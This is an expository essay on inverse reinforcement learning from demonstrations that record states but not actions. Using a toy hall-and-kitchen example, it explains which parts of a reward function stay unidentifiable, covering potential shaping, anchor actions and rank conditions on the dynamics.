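# What demonstrations without actions reveal about a reward function

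## Demonstrations without actions: the setting and three kinds of loss

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its aims are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or act according to how good it is for the agent. Ng and Russell gave the problem its usual form in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the policies that are optimal for it. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

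*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines a demonstration in the usual way, as a sequence of states paired with the action the expert took in each. An action-free demonstration has only the states, in order. Film of someone crossing a room, for example, shows where she was from moment to moment but not how hard she pushed off the floor. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "learning from observation" for imitation that starts from such records. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) uses "inverse reinforcement learning from observation" when the learner also infers a reward.

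Such records are common because actions are usually harder to record than positions. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a person who teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand. The robot can log its joint angles, which are states, and its joint torques, which are actions, but only if the demonstrator has access to the robot. Video is far easier to get. *Ego Guidance* (2026), a study of robot training on first-person film of people, notes that precise action labels are expensive, so most of the available material is video alone. Adding the labels afterwards is laborious. *Ego4WAM* (2026) lists hand reconstruction, camera tracking and quality control over time as part of the work, and failed reconstructions further reduce the usable data.

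Other sources also omit actions. Motion capture records body positions but not muscle forces. An employment register may list the job someone held each year but not the offers she turned down. GPS traces record the roads a driver took. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the econometric and machine-learning literatures, describes a project that fitted route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Sometimes the missing action can be inferred, as when a GPS trace shows which way a driver turned at a junction because left and right lead to different roads. In other cases it can't, because different actions can produce the same record. Two people can lift a cup along the same path with quite different grips, for example.

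### The hall and the kitchen

Most of the theory treats behaviour as a Markov decision process. A small example shows its parts. A person stands in a hall. Each minute she can walk to the kitchen, run to the kitchen or stay where she is. Walking and running both get her there within the minute, and once she is in the kitchen she remains there. A camera takes one picture a minute, from which an observer can tell only whether she is in the hall or the kitchen.

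The states are the hall and the kitchen, and the actions are walking, running and staying. The dynamics are the probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$, given the state $s$ and the action $a$. Here they are all zero or one. From the hall, walking and running both lead to the kitchen, and staying leads back to the hall. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The modeller decides what counts as a state, and in this example that decision hides the difference between walking and running. A camera that took 25 pictures a second would show her speed, and so reveal whether she walked or ran.

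Her policy is the set of probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ with which she takes each action in each state. Together with the dynamics it determines how she moves between states:

$$T_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

In the hall, the probability of a picture of the kitchen next is $\pi(\text{walk}|\text{hall}) + \pi(\text{run}|\text{hall})$. The camera supplies evidence about that sum.

The reward measures how good each minute is for her, and the discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ sets how much less she cares about later minutes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten minutes away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\right]$, where $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

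An agent who maximised this total exactly would, as a rule, do the same thing every time she was in the same state. Real people don't, and a model that says they do cannot account for the data at all. Much of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal agent, who takes better actions more often without always taking the best. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on as usual afterwards:

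$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random her choices are. If one action is worth one unit more than another, she takes it about 7.4 times as often when $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.7 times as often when $\lambda = 1$, and 1.6 times as often when $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the probability that she takes a highest-value action approaches one. The value of a state to her is $V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, which equals her expected discounted reward plus a bonus, in each state she visits, for spreading her choices evenly.

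Rawat and Rust doubt that people want such a bonus, and give the reading that economists prefer. Each action carries a small extra reward or penalty that varies from one occasion to the next and that the person perceives but the observer does not. She may be hungry one evening, for example, and have a sore foot on another. If these shocks follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the Gumbel), a person who always maximises her total reward, shocks included, makes each choice with the probability given by the formula above. The same mathematics therefore fits both readings, with $\lambda$ measuring a taste for variety in the first and the size of the shocks in the second.

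An occupancy measure, which also recurs in the theory, is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state, $\mu(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$, in each state-action pair, $\mu(s,a) = \mu(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, or in each transition, $\mu(s,s') = \mu(s)\,T_\pi(s'|s)$. Burnwal and colleagues show why the difference between state and transition occupancy matters with an expert who moves clockwise round a circle and an imitator who moves anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so their state occupancies are the same. An action-free demonstration keeps the order of the states, which distinguishes the two.

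### What a reward can depend on

The person in the hall may care about where she is, about moving from one place to another, or about what she has to do to get there. A state reward $r(s)$ depends only on where she is. For example, the kitchen is warm and the hall is cold, so she values every minute in the kitchen. A transition reward $r(s,s')$ depends on a state and the one that follows it. If the kitchen door squeaks and she hates the noise, it bothers her only in the minute when she goes through. An action-dependent reward $f(s,a)$ can differ between actions even when they have the same outcome. Running and walking both get her to the kitchen by the next picture, but only running leaves her out of breath. An effort cost is a penalty on the action itself, whether for force, energy or control.

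A state reward is a transition reward that ignores the second state. Anyone who knows the dynamics can also turn a transition reward into an action-dependent one by averaging over the possible next states: $f(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,r(s,s')$. Cao and colleagues apply this averaging even to rewards that depend on state, action and next state, and note that the fuller form adds nothing when the dynamics are fixed. The reverse conversion is not always possible. Walking and running lead to the same next state, so any transition reward gives them the same average, and none can express a dislike of running.

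The averaged reward also depends on the current dynamics. Suppose someone puts up a partition that lengthens the way to the kitchen, so that walking gets her there within the minute only half the time and otherwise leaves her in the hall. The expected penalty from the squeak is now half as large per attempt, since half of her attempts never reach the door. The transition reward accounts for this without being changed, while the old average still applies the full penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that knowing a reward only up to what this averaging preserves is not enough to transfer it to new environments.

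### Recovering a reward and copying behaviour

An observer with a demonstration could also copy the behaviour without inferring the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns right at an intersection. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of copying, learns to turn right there, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the features of the route that made the driver turn. Copying may be enough if the roads and the car never change.

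On the longer route to the kitchen, a copied policy would keep the old proportions of walking and running. The person would probably run more, and how much more depends on how strongly she dislikes running compared with how much she wants to be in the kitchen, both of which are part of her reward. Cao and colleagues want to recover a reward so that they can predict what agents will do in other settings like this one. They connect this aim with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model of their old behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy.

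Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that it would be hard to predict the effects of a lower one from past behaviour alone. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax, and used those estimates to compute what they would do under other rates. In a robotics simulation, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant". An agent that had matched the expert's behaviour failed completely, while one with a transferable reward developed a new crawling gait.

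Neither case shows that inferred rewards transfer in general. The prediction depends on how accurate the inferred reward is, and more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. Recorded actions don't always help an imitator much. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot with a low speed limit gains little from the exact commands of a faster one, and that a record of states can still be useful when the two bodies differ.

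### Three kinds of loss

Even a complete record of actions does not fully determine the reward. For instance, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a reward that is constant everywhere makes every policy optimal. The loss from missing actions is the additional information about the reward that an observer can't recover without them. This loss comes in three kinds, and more recordings help with only one of them.

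Some parts of the reward cannot be recovered from any amount of data of the given kind. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data, under the stated assumptions, leave only one candidate. In the long run, the camera gives the exact probability that she leaves the hall in a given minute. More pictures cannot distinguish two rewards that imply the same probability and differ only in how often she walks rather than runs across. A microphone that picked up her footsteps might distinguish them, as might pictures of her after the partition goes up.

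Other parts become identifiable once the observer assumes something about the demonstrator. One could assume that she cares only about where she is, which sets the penalty for effort to zero. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, such as an exit option with zero reward, and that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. They usually take the discount factor as known too. These assumptions may be reasonable, but the inferred reward depends on them. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can yield a model that fits the behaviour perfectly but gets the rewards wrong and mispredicts behaviour in new circumstances. Two observers could watch the same film of the hall, one convinced that she doesn't mind running and the other that she strongly dislikes it. Both could fit the film exactly and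 still disagree about how much she likes the kitchen.

The remaining losses depend on how much data the observer has. Cao and colleagues separate estimating a policy from inferring a reward once the policy is known. When actions are recorded, the observer can estimate the policy by counting the fraction of visits to a state in which the agent took a given action. Without recorded actions, the observer can count only moves between states. Both counts give rough estimates when the record is short. If the person leaves the hall in about half of the minutes she spends there, a hundred such minutes give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of five percentage points, and ten thousand reduce the error to half a point.

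A learner may also have to practise. A robot that has watched the film has evidence that the kitchen comes after the hall, but none about which motor commands would take it there. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, study a learner in this position. The expert supplies only sequences of observations, so the learner cannot use behaviour cloning, which requires the expert's actions. Instead, it tries actions at random and uses the results to find a policy that produces observations like the expert's.

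Another approach, which Burnwal and colleagues describe, is to train a model on the learner's own trials to predict the action from two successive states, then use its predictions to fill in the expert's missing actions. This can take a great many trials, and trials can be risky. In the hall it would also fail however much the robot practised. A robot that had practised walking and running equally often would label half her crossings as walking and half as running, whatever she had done.

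## What stays undetermined even when actions are recorded

Suppose a microphone in the hall picks up the person's footsteps, so the record shows whether she walked, ran or stayed in each minute. The observer can watch for as many minutes as he likes. Cao and colleagues point out that a soft-optimal agent takes every action with some positive probability. A long enough record therefore contains every action in every state she can keep returning to, and the observer can work out her policy and the dynamics by counting. Missing actions can't explain whatever he still doesn't know about her reward, so that remaining uncertainty is the benchmark for judging what an action-free demonstration loses.

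### A demonstrator who always takes the best action

If the person acts optimally and always walks to the kitchen, the observer learns that walking is at least as good for her as running or staying, but not how large the difference is. She may like the kitchen slightly more than the hall, or a thousand times more, or she may not care at all, since a constant reward fits any behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe another reward that always fits, which gives any positive amount for the action she took in each state and nothing for the others. Since one can construct such a reward for any behaviour, its fit is no evidence that it is her actual reward.

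For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on a theorem of Ng and Russell to express what such a demonstrator reveals as a list of linear inequalities. In each state, taking the observed action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action, if the demonstrator carries on as usual afterwards. If the person always walks, the inequalities for the hall require only that a minute in the kitchen be worth at least as much as a minute in the hall.

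Amin and Singh divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. "Representational" unidentifiability concerns rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, has no effect on behaviour, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward in this category, because no experiment can rule it out. "Experimental" unidentifiability concerns rewards that fit the behaviour in the observed environment equally well but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

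*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the full set of rewards that fit an optimal policy. Each state can have any value. Those values determine the expected reward of the optimal actions, and every other action can have any reward low enough to keep it suboptimal.

### One reward for every value function

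A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more, because how often she picks a worse action shows how much worse it is. Suppose that in the hall she walks in 50% of minutes, runs in 10% and stays in 40%, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. She walks five times as often as she runs, so walking must be worth $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ units more to her. This calculation assumes that her choices follow the exponential formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real human demonstrations rarely fit such a formula perfectly.

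Taking logarithms of that formula gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s).$$

The observer knows $\pi$, $T$, $\gamma$ and, by assumption, $\lambda$. He doesn't know the reward $f$ or the value function $V$. If someone told him $V$, he could solve for $f$. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy gives him no help with $V$. Their Theorem 1 takes any policy $\pi$ in which every action has positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then yields the policy $\pi$ with $v$ as its value function:

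$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

There can be at most one such reward, because the earlier equation has only one solution for $f$ once $V = v$. The proof must still show that every $v$ works, meaning that an agent with the reward built from $v$ really does have the value function $v$. Let $V$ be her actual value function, and let $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ be the gap between the two. Substituting the constructed reward into the formula for $V$ gives

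$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions, and each exponent in it is $\gamma$ times an average of gaps. Therefore, $g_{\max} \le \gamma g_{\max}$ in the state with the largest gap. Since $\gamma < 1$, the largest gap can't be positive. Similarly, $g_{\min} \ge \gamma g_{\min}$ in the state with the smallest gap, so the smallest gap can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state, so $V = v$. Substituting $v$ into the choice formula gives the policy $\pi$.

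The theorem produces the following three rewards for the person in the hall, if staying is her only action in the kitchen. All three lead her to walk, run and stay in exactly the observed proportions.

| | $v$(hall) | $v$(kitchen) | Walk | Run | Stay in hall | Stay in kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen reward | 9.16 | 10 | −0.53 | −2.14 | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing reward | 9.16 | 0 | 8.47 | 6.86 | 0 | 0 |
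| Myopic reward | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.92 | 0 |

With the kitchen reward, she likes being in the kitchen and slightly dislikes the trip. With the crossing reward, she gets nothing from being in the kitchen but greatly enjoys going there. The myopic reward is the logarithm of her choice probabilities. It gives both rooms the same value, so where she ends up doesn't influence what she does.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free, one value $v(s)$ for each state. With 100 states and five actions, the reward has 500 numbers, and the policy provides 400 constraints on them.

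The hall example has four rewards and two constraints, which leaves two free numbers. One only adds the same amount to every reward. The other is how much better a minute in the kitchen is than a minute of staying in the hall, which is 1 for the kitchen reward, 0 for the crossing reward and 0.92 for the myopic reward. A complete record of her actions can't determine this second number, though it does determine how much she dislikes running compared with walking. That difference is 1.61 in every row of the table, because both actions lead to the same room and the value of that room cancels out.

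### Potential shaping

The free part of the reward was already familiar from work on reward design. Designers sometimes add bonuses to help a machine learn faster, but these can backfire. A robot that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for stepping away, may learn to go back and forth. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied which additions are safe. The safe ones, known as potential shaping, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$.

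If we add up these extras over a whole run, with discounting, the potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy that starts there, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, may change which policy is optimal unless we assume more about the environment.

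Any two rewards from Cao and colleagues' theorem differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. The potential is the difference between the two rewards' value functions. For example, giving the kitchen a potential of 10 and the hall zero turns the kitchen reward into the crossing reward. This adds 9 to each crossing and subtracts 1 from each minute in the kitchen. Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity if the agent is soft-optimal and her reward depends on state and action. It doesn't for a perfectly optimal agent in a single environment, because the rewards of actions she never takes can vary in other ways too.

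Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, attributes this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for models in which people respond to random shocks. Their proof dates from 2002, almost two decades before Cao and colleagues. As Kang restates it, two rewards that imply the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount factor differ only by a potential.

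In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to general state and action spaces, which can include continuous positions and forces, over a finite number of steps. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from changes to state-action pairs the agent has zero probability of visiting. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version in which both the policy and the reward can change over time. Each state has a separate free value at each step before the end, so a task with $n$ states and $T$ steps leaves $nT$ numbers undetermined.

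### Choosing one reward from the set

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy was the anchor action. In Rust's model of bus-engine replacement, for instance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies its cost. Kang shows how an anchor $a_s$ with zero reward determines everything else. Setting $f(s,a_s) = 0$ in the logarithmic equation gives

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s') - \lambda \log \pi(a_s|s).$$

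This gives one equation for each state, with no unknown reward in it, and the equations have a unique solution. The observer can solve them for $V$ and then compute the reward of every other action.

If the observer takes staying as the anchor in both rooms, the equations give a value of 9.16 for the hall and zero for the kitchen, so he recovers the crossing reward. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair for behaviour in the old hall. But if the person has the kitchen reward, the observer has wrongly assumed that being in the kitchen is worth nothing to her, and the model compensates by assigning a very large reward to crossing. Rawat and Rust's warning about anchors applies to this kind of mistake.

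Other methods use different rules to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward by least squares, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation after showing that shaping leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. *Efficient Reward Identification* narrows the set by assuming in advance that the reward is sparse or low-rank. These rules can produce a unique reward, but the demonstrations can't show that it is the person's own.

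### Why the free part matters when the environment changes

In the original hall, the choice among the three rewards in the table makes no difference. Under all three, a soft-optimal person behaves the same way and a perfectly optimal person always walks. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is a problem only if the candidate rewards lead to different results in the intended use. They find that, in a fixed environment, demonstrations from a soft-optimal agent are enough to compute an optimal policy.

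Now let the partition go up, so that half of her walks fail, while running still always gets her to the kitchen. If each row of the table gives her reward for the action itself, whether or not she arrives, the predictions for a minute in the hall are very different:

| | Walk | Run | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen reward | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Crossing reward | 79% | 0.01% | 21% |
| Myopic reward | 50% | 10% | 40% |

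With the kitchen reward, she runs more than before because walking has become less reliable. With the crossing reward, she almost stops running, because a failed walk leaves her in the hall, where she can enjoy another one. The myopic reward predicts no change under these or any other new dynamics, so an observer who used it would only be copying her old behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic.

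Shaping can do this damage even though Ng and colleagues proved it safe in every environment, because their proof concerns bonuses for moves between states. If the extra 9 in the crossing reward is a bonus for arriving in the kitchen, the prediction after the partition is the same as with the kitchen reward. The prediction goes wrong when the 9 is attached to the act of walking, which is the same mistake as charging her for the squeaky door when she never reaches it. Every walk in the old hall succeeded, so no recording could have distinguished these two readings. Changing the discount factor would also break the cancellation, because the size of the bonus depends on $\gamma$.

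Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that can depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any expected reward in the new environment. This is because a single environment determines only the average reward over next states, and leaves the reward for impossible transitions entirely open. Before the partition, for example, the person never walked for a minute and found herself still in the hall, so we can't tell from her behaviour how she would feel about it. When the reward depends only on state and action, the ambiguity is limited to the $n$ free numbers.

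Extra evidence or assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant, and assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also help. When no such evidence or assumption is available, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of candidate rewards and choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. They object to the common practice of treating an arbitrary reward from the set as the true one. Their method also reports the worst-case loss, so the user can see whether the data are good enough for the task.

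Lazzati and Metelli simulate a person, Alice, who travels along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, and who values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. It has six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, and the rewards that fit them give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could give an answer that is wrong by about 1.64. Even the robust estimate doesn't establish that Alice prefers steering right, because the range includes negative numbers. Sampling error doesn't contribute to the width of the range, because the algorithm was given the exact policies and dynamics.

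## What removing the actions hides when the dynamics are known

Suppose the microphone breaks and the observer has only the camera again. He still knows the dynamics, so he knows where walking, running and staying lead. An observer who had to learn this from the same film would face a harder problem. With unlimited film, he learns the one-step probabilities, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)$, exactly. Longer sequences add no information, because the person's choice depends only on the room she is in, which makes the probability of any sequence a product of these one-step probabilities. He can therefore learn about her reward only through this sum.

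The same sum appears in economics when researchers can't observe people's actions. Voters can see what a state government spends, for example, but not how hard the governor works. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, Hu and Xin (2019) describe the observed transitions as a mixture of the next-state distributions for each hidden action, weighted by the probability of that action.

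### Recovering the policy from the next states

For a state with $k$ actions, the known dynamics form a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible next state. Each row lists the probabilities of the next states after that action. The observer knows the rows and, from the film, their weighted average. He wants to find the weights, which are the policy at that state.

The average is a linear function of the weights. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights included), then only one policy gives the observed average. The observer can solve for that policy, so removing the actions hides nothing. If the rows are not independent, he can shift probability between actions without changing the average. The number of independent ways to do so is $k$ minus the rank of the table, where the rank is the largest number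 of linearly independent rows.

This is the table for the hall:

| | Next picture: hall | Next picture: kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 |
| Run | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 |

There are three actions but the rank is two, because walking and running have the same row. The film therefore hides one direction, which moves probability from walking to running.

Even when every action has a different row, the film may not reveal how often she takes each one. With the partition up, walking gets her to the kitchen half the time, so its row becomes ½ and ½. All three rows are now different, but the rank is still two, because walking has the same outcome probabilities as tossing a coin to decide between running and staying. If she walked in 20 fewer minutes out of a hundred, and ran in 10 more and stayed in 10 more, the film would show the same frequencies. With only two possible next states, the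 rank can never exceed two, so with three or more actions, some changes in how often she takes each one are always hidden.

Now suppose that a failed walk leaves her in the doorway, where the camera can see her, instead of back in the hall. The table gains a column and its rows become independent. If her minutes in the hall end in the doorway 30% of the time, in the kitchen 50% and in the hall 20%, she must be walking in 60% of them, because half of her walks end in the doorway. The other half end in the kitchen, which accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points there, and running accounts for the other 20. The observer now knows her policy exactly, but he still can't tell whether she walked or ran on any particular trip to the kitchen, only that three in five of those trips were walks.

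A poor microphone would also be enough. If it picks up 90% of her runs and 20% of her walks, and the observer knows these rates, he can distinguish noisy crossings, silent crossings and minutes when she stays, and the three rows are independent. The 2020 revision of Hu and Xin's paper also covers choices that are partly unavailable. In practice, the estimate is unreliable when two rows are nearly the same. If the microphone picked up 21% of runs and 20% of walks, the rank would still be three, but an error of half a percentage point in the rate of noisy crossings would change the estimated share of running by 50 points.

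Hu and Xin assume a version of this condition for records with a limited number of distinct states. The matrix of outcome distributions must be invertible, so different hidden choices must affect the next state in sufficiently different ways. They need further conditions because they infer the outcome distributions as well as the policy.

### How much of the reward is hidden

The rank condition concerns the policy, but combining it with Cao and colleagues' theorem gives a count for the reward. Neither they nor Hu and Xin state this count, which is derived here and assumes that every action has positive probability.

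By the theorem, each pair of a policy and a value function corresponds to exactly one reward, and recorded actions leave only the $n$ values free. Without the actions, the observer can also vary the policy at state $s$ in $k - \text{rank}_s$ directions. Two different pairs never give the same reward, because a reward determines both the policy and the value function. The rewards that fit the film therefore form a set of dimension

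$$n + \sum_s (k - \text{rank}_s).$$

Counting constraints gives the same answer. The reward consists of $nk$ numbers. At state $s$, the film gives $\text{rank}_s - 1$ independent constraints, one fewer than the rank because the probabilities of the next states sum to one. Subtracting the constraints for all states from $nk$ gives the formula above. In the earlier example with 100 states and five actions, recorded actions gave 400 constraints and left 100 numbers free. If the five actions in each state lead to only three different next states, with no randomness, the film gives 200 constraints and leaves 300 numbers free.

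Assuming that she is soft-optimal can't rule out any of the hidden policies, because the theorem provides a reward for every policy in which all actions have positive probability. Restricting the reward can rule them out. For example, if she cares only about states or transitions, walking and running must be equally good, so she must do them equally often. For rewards of that kind, removing the actions loses no information.

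In the formula, the hidden directions in the policy depend only on the dynamics, provided that every action has positive probability, while the $n$ free values also depend on how the agent chooses actions. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the ambiguity may no longer be exactly potential shaping if the agent has a different preference for randomness, such as one that leaves some actions unused, or if she must obey safety constraints.

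Unused actions can also make the film more informative than the rank suggests. With the partition up and no camera on the doorway, the rank is two. But if she reaches the kitchen every time she starts a minute in the hall, she must always be running, because walking or staying would sometimes leave her in the hall.

### Walking, running and the combined term

Take the partition down again. Suppose she now walks in 60% of her minutes in the hall, runs in 20% and stays in 20%, with $\lambda = 1$. With recorded actions, the observer can compare walking and running as before:

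$$f(\text{walk}) - f(\text{run}) = \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

From the film, he learns only that she leaves the hall in 80% of minutes and stays in 20%. To see what this says about the reward, add up the terms for the two ways of leaving in the soft-optimal choice formula. Both include the value of the kitchen, so it factors out:

$$e^{f(\text{walk}) + \gamma V(\text{kitchen})} + e^{f(\text{run}) + \gamma V(\text{kitchen})} = e^{F + \gamma V(\text{kitchen})},$$

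$$F = \log\left(e^{f(\text{walk})} + e^{f(\text{run})}\right).$$

The film would look the same if she had a single way to leave, with reward $F$. This combined term is all that survives of the two separate rewards. The film compares it with the reward for staying:

$$F + \gamma V(\text{kitchen}) - f(\text{stay}) - \gamma V(\text{hall}) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The values of the two rooms are the free numbers from the benchmark. To set them aside, suppose that both rooms have the same value to her and that a minute of staying in the hall has zero reward. Then $F = 1.39$. Each row of the following table fits the film perfectly:

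| Walks | Runs | $f$(walk) | $f$(run) | $F$ | Reaches the kitchen with the partition up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 70% |
| 79% | 1% | 1.37 | −3.00 | 1.39 | 40.5% |

The last column gives the share of her minutes in the hall that end in the kitchen once the partition is up. She values both rooms equally, so the partition doesn't change her choices, but half of her walks now fail. An observer with recorded actions would have known that the first row was right and predicted 50%. An observer with only the film could defend any prediction between 40% and 80%.

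The combined term does limit the separate rewards. Neither can exceed 1.39, and the larger must be at least 0.69. The smaller has no lower limit, since she may dislike running so much that she hardly ever does it. In general, if $m$ actions lead to the same next state, the reward of the best one is at most $\lambda \log m$ below the combined term. When the temperature is low, the film therefore gives a good estimate of the reward for the best way of making a move, but it can still reveal very little about the others.

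### Extra ways to act can look like extra reward

An observer may also not know how many ways there are to make a move. Suppose the person in the film likes walking and running equally, with a reward of 0.69 for each, as in the second row of the table. An observer who believes that walking is the only way to the kitchen will explain the same film by giving walking a reward of 1.39. The extra 0.69 is $\log 2$, which comes from her having two ways to get there and isn't part of her reward for either.

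With $m$ equally good ways, the error is $\lambda \log m$, so ten ways would add 2.30 when $\lambda = 1$. The error can also change the sign of the inferred reward. If walking and running each had a reward of −0.5, she would still leave the hall in about 55% of minutes, because she has two ways to leave and only one way to stay. The observer would conclude that she slightly enjoys the trip, with a reward of 0.19, although she dislikes both ways of making it.

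When the ways are not equally good, the combined term equals their average reward, weighted by how often she uses each, plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the split. Entropy measures how evenly she divides her choices. If she walks three times as often as she runs, the average reward is 0.82 and the entropy is 0.56, so the combined term is 1.39.

Whether this extra amount is a benefit to her depends on why her choices are random. If she likes variety, it is what she gains from varying how she gets to the kitchen. On the economists' reading, each way has its own random shock on each occasion, so two ways give her two chances of a good one. She is better off for having both, but the gain comes from the shocks and shouldn't count towards the reward for walking. The shocks may also be related, as when hunger makes both walking and running to the kitchen more attractive one evening. If the two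 always had exactly the same shock, a second, equally good way would make no difference to how often she left, and the observer who believed there was only one way would infer the right reward. The observer can't tell from any film of the hall which of these cases holds.

An observer who sees only the moves may treat each one as a single option, even if several actions could produce it. This error does no harm if every move can be made in the same number of equally good ways, because it then adds the same amount to every inferred reward. It matters when the numbers differ. For example, if a robot's operator can bring its arm to one pose with many combinations of joint forces and to another with only a few, the observer will tend to overestimate how much the operator likes the first pose.

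It can also make predictions wrong. With the partition up, the observer who believes she has only one way to get to the kitchen expects half her trips to fail, so he predicts that she will reach it in 40% of minutes. If she walks and runs equally often, she reaches it in 60%, because her runs never fail.

### Why deterministic dynamics are not enough

Even in a deterministic environment, an observer can't always infer the action from the states. Determinism means that the current state and the action determine the next state, but inferring the action requires that only one action lead from the current state to the next. The hall is deterministic, for example, yet a crossing doesn't show whether she walked or ran. In any deterministic environment, the rank at a state is the number of different next states its actions lead to, and each action beyond that number adds a hidden direction.

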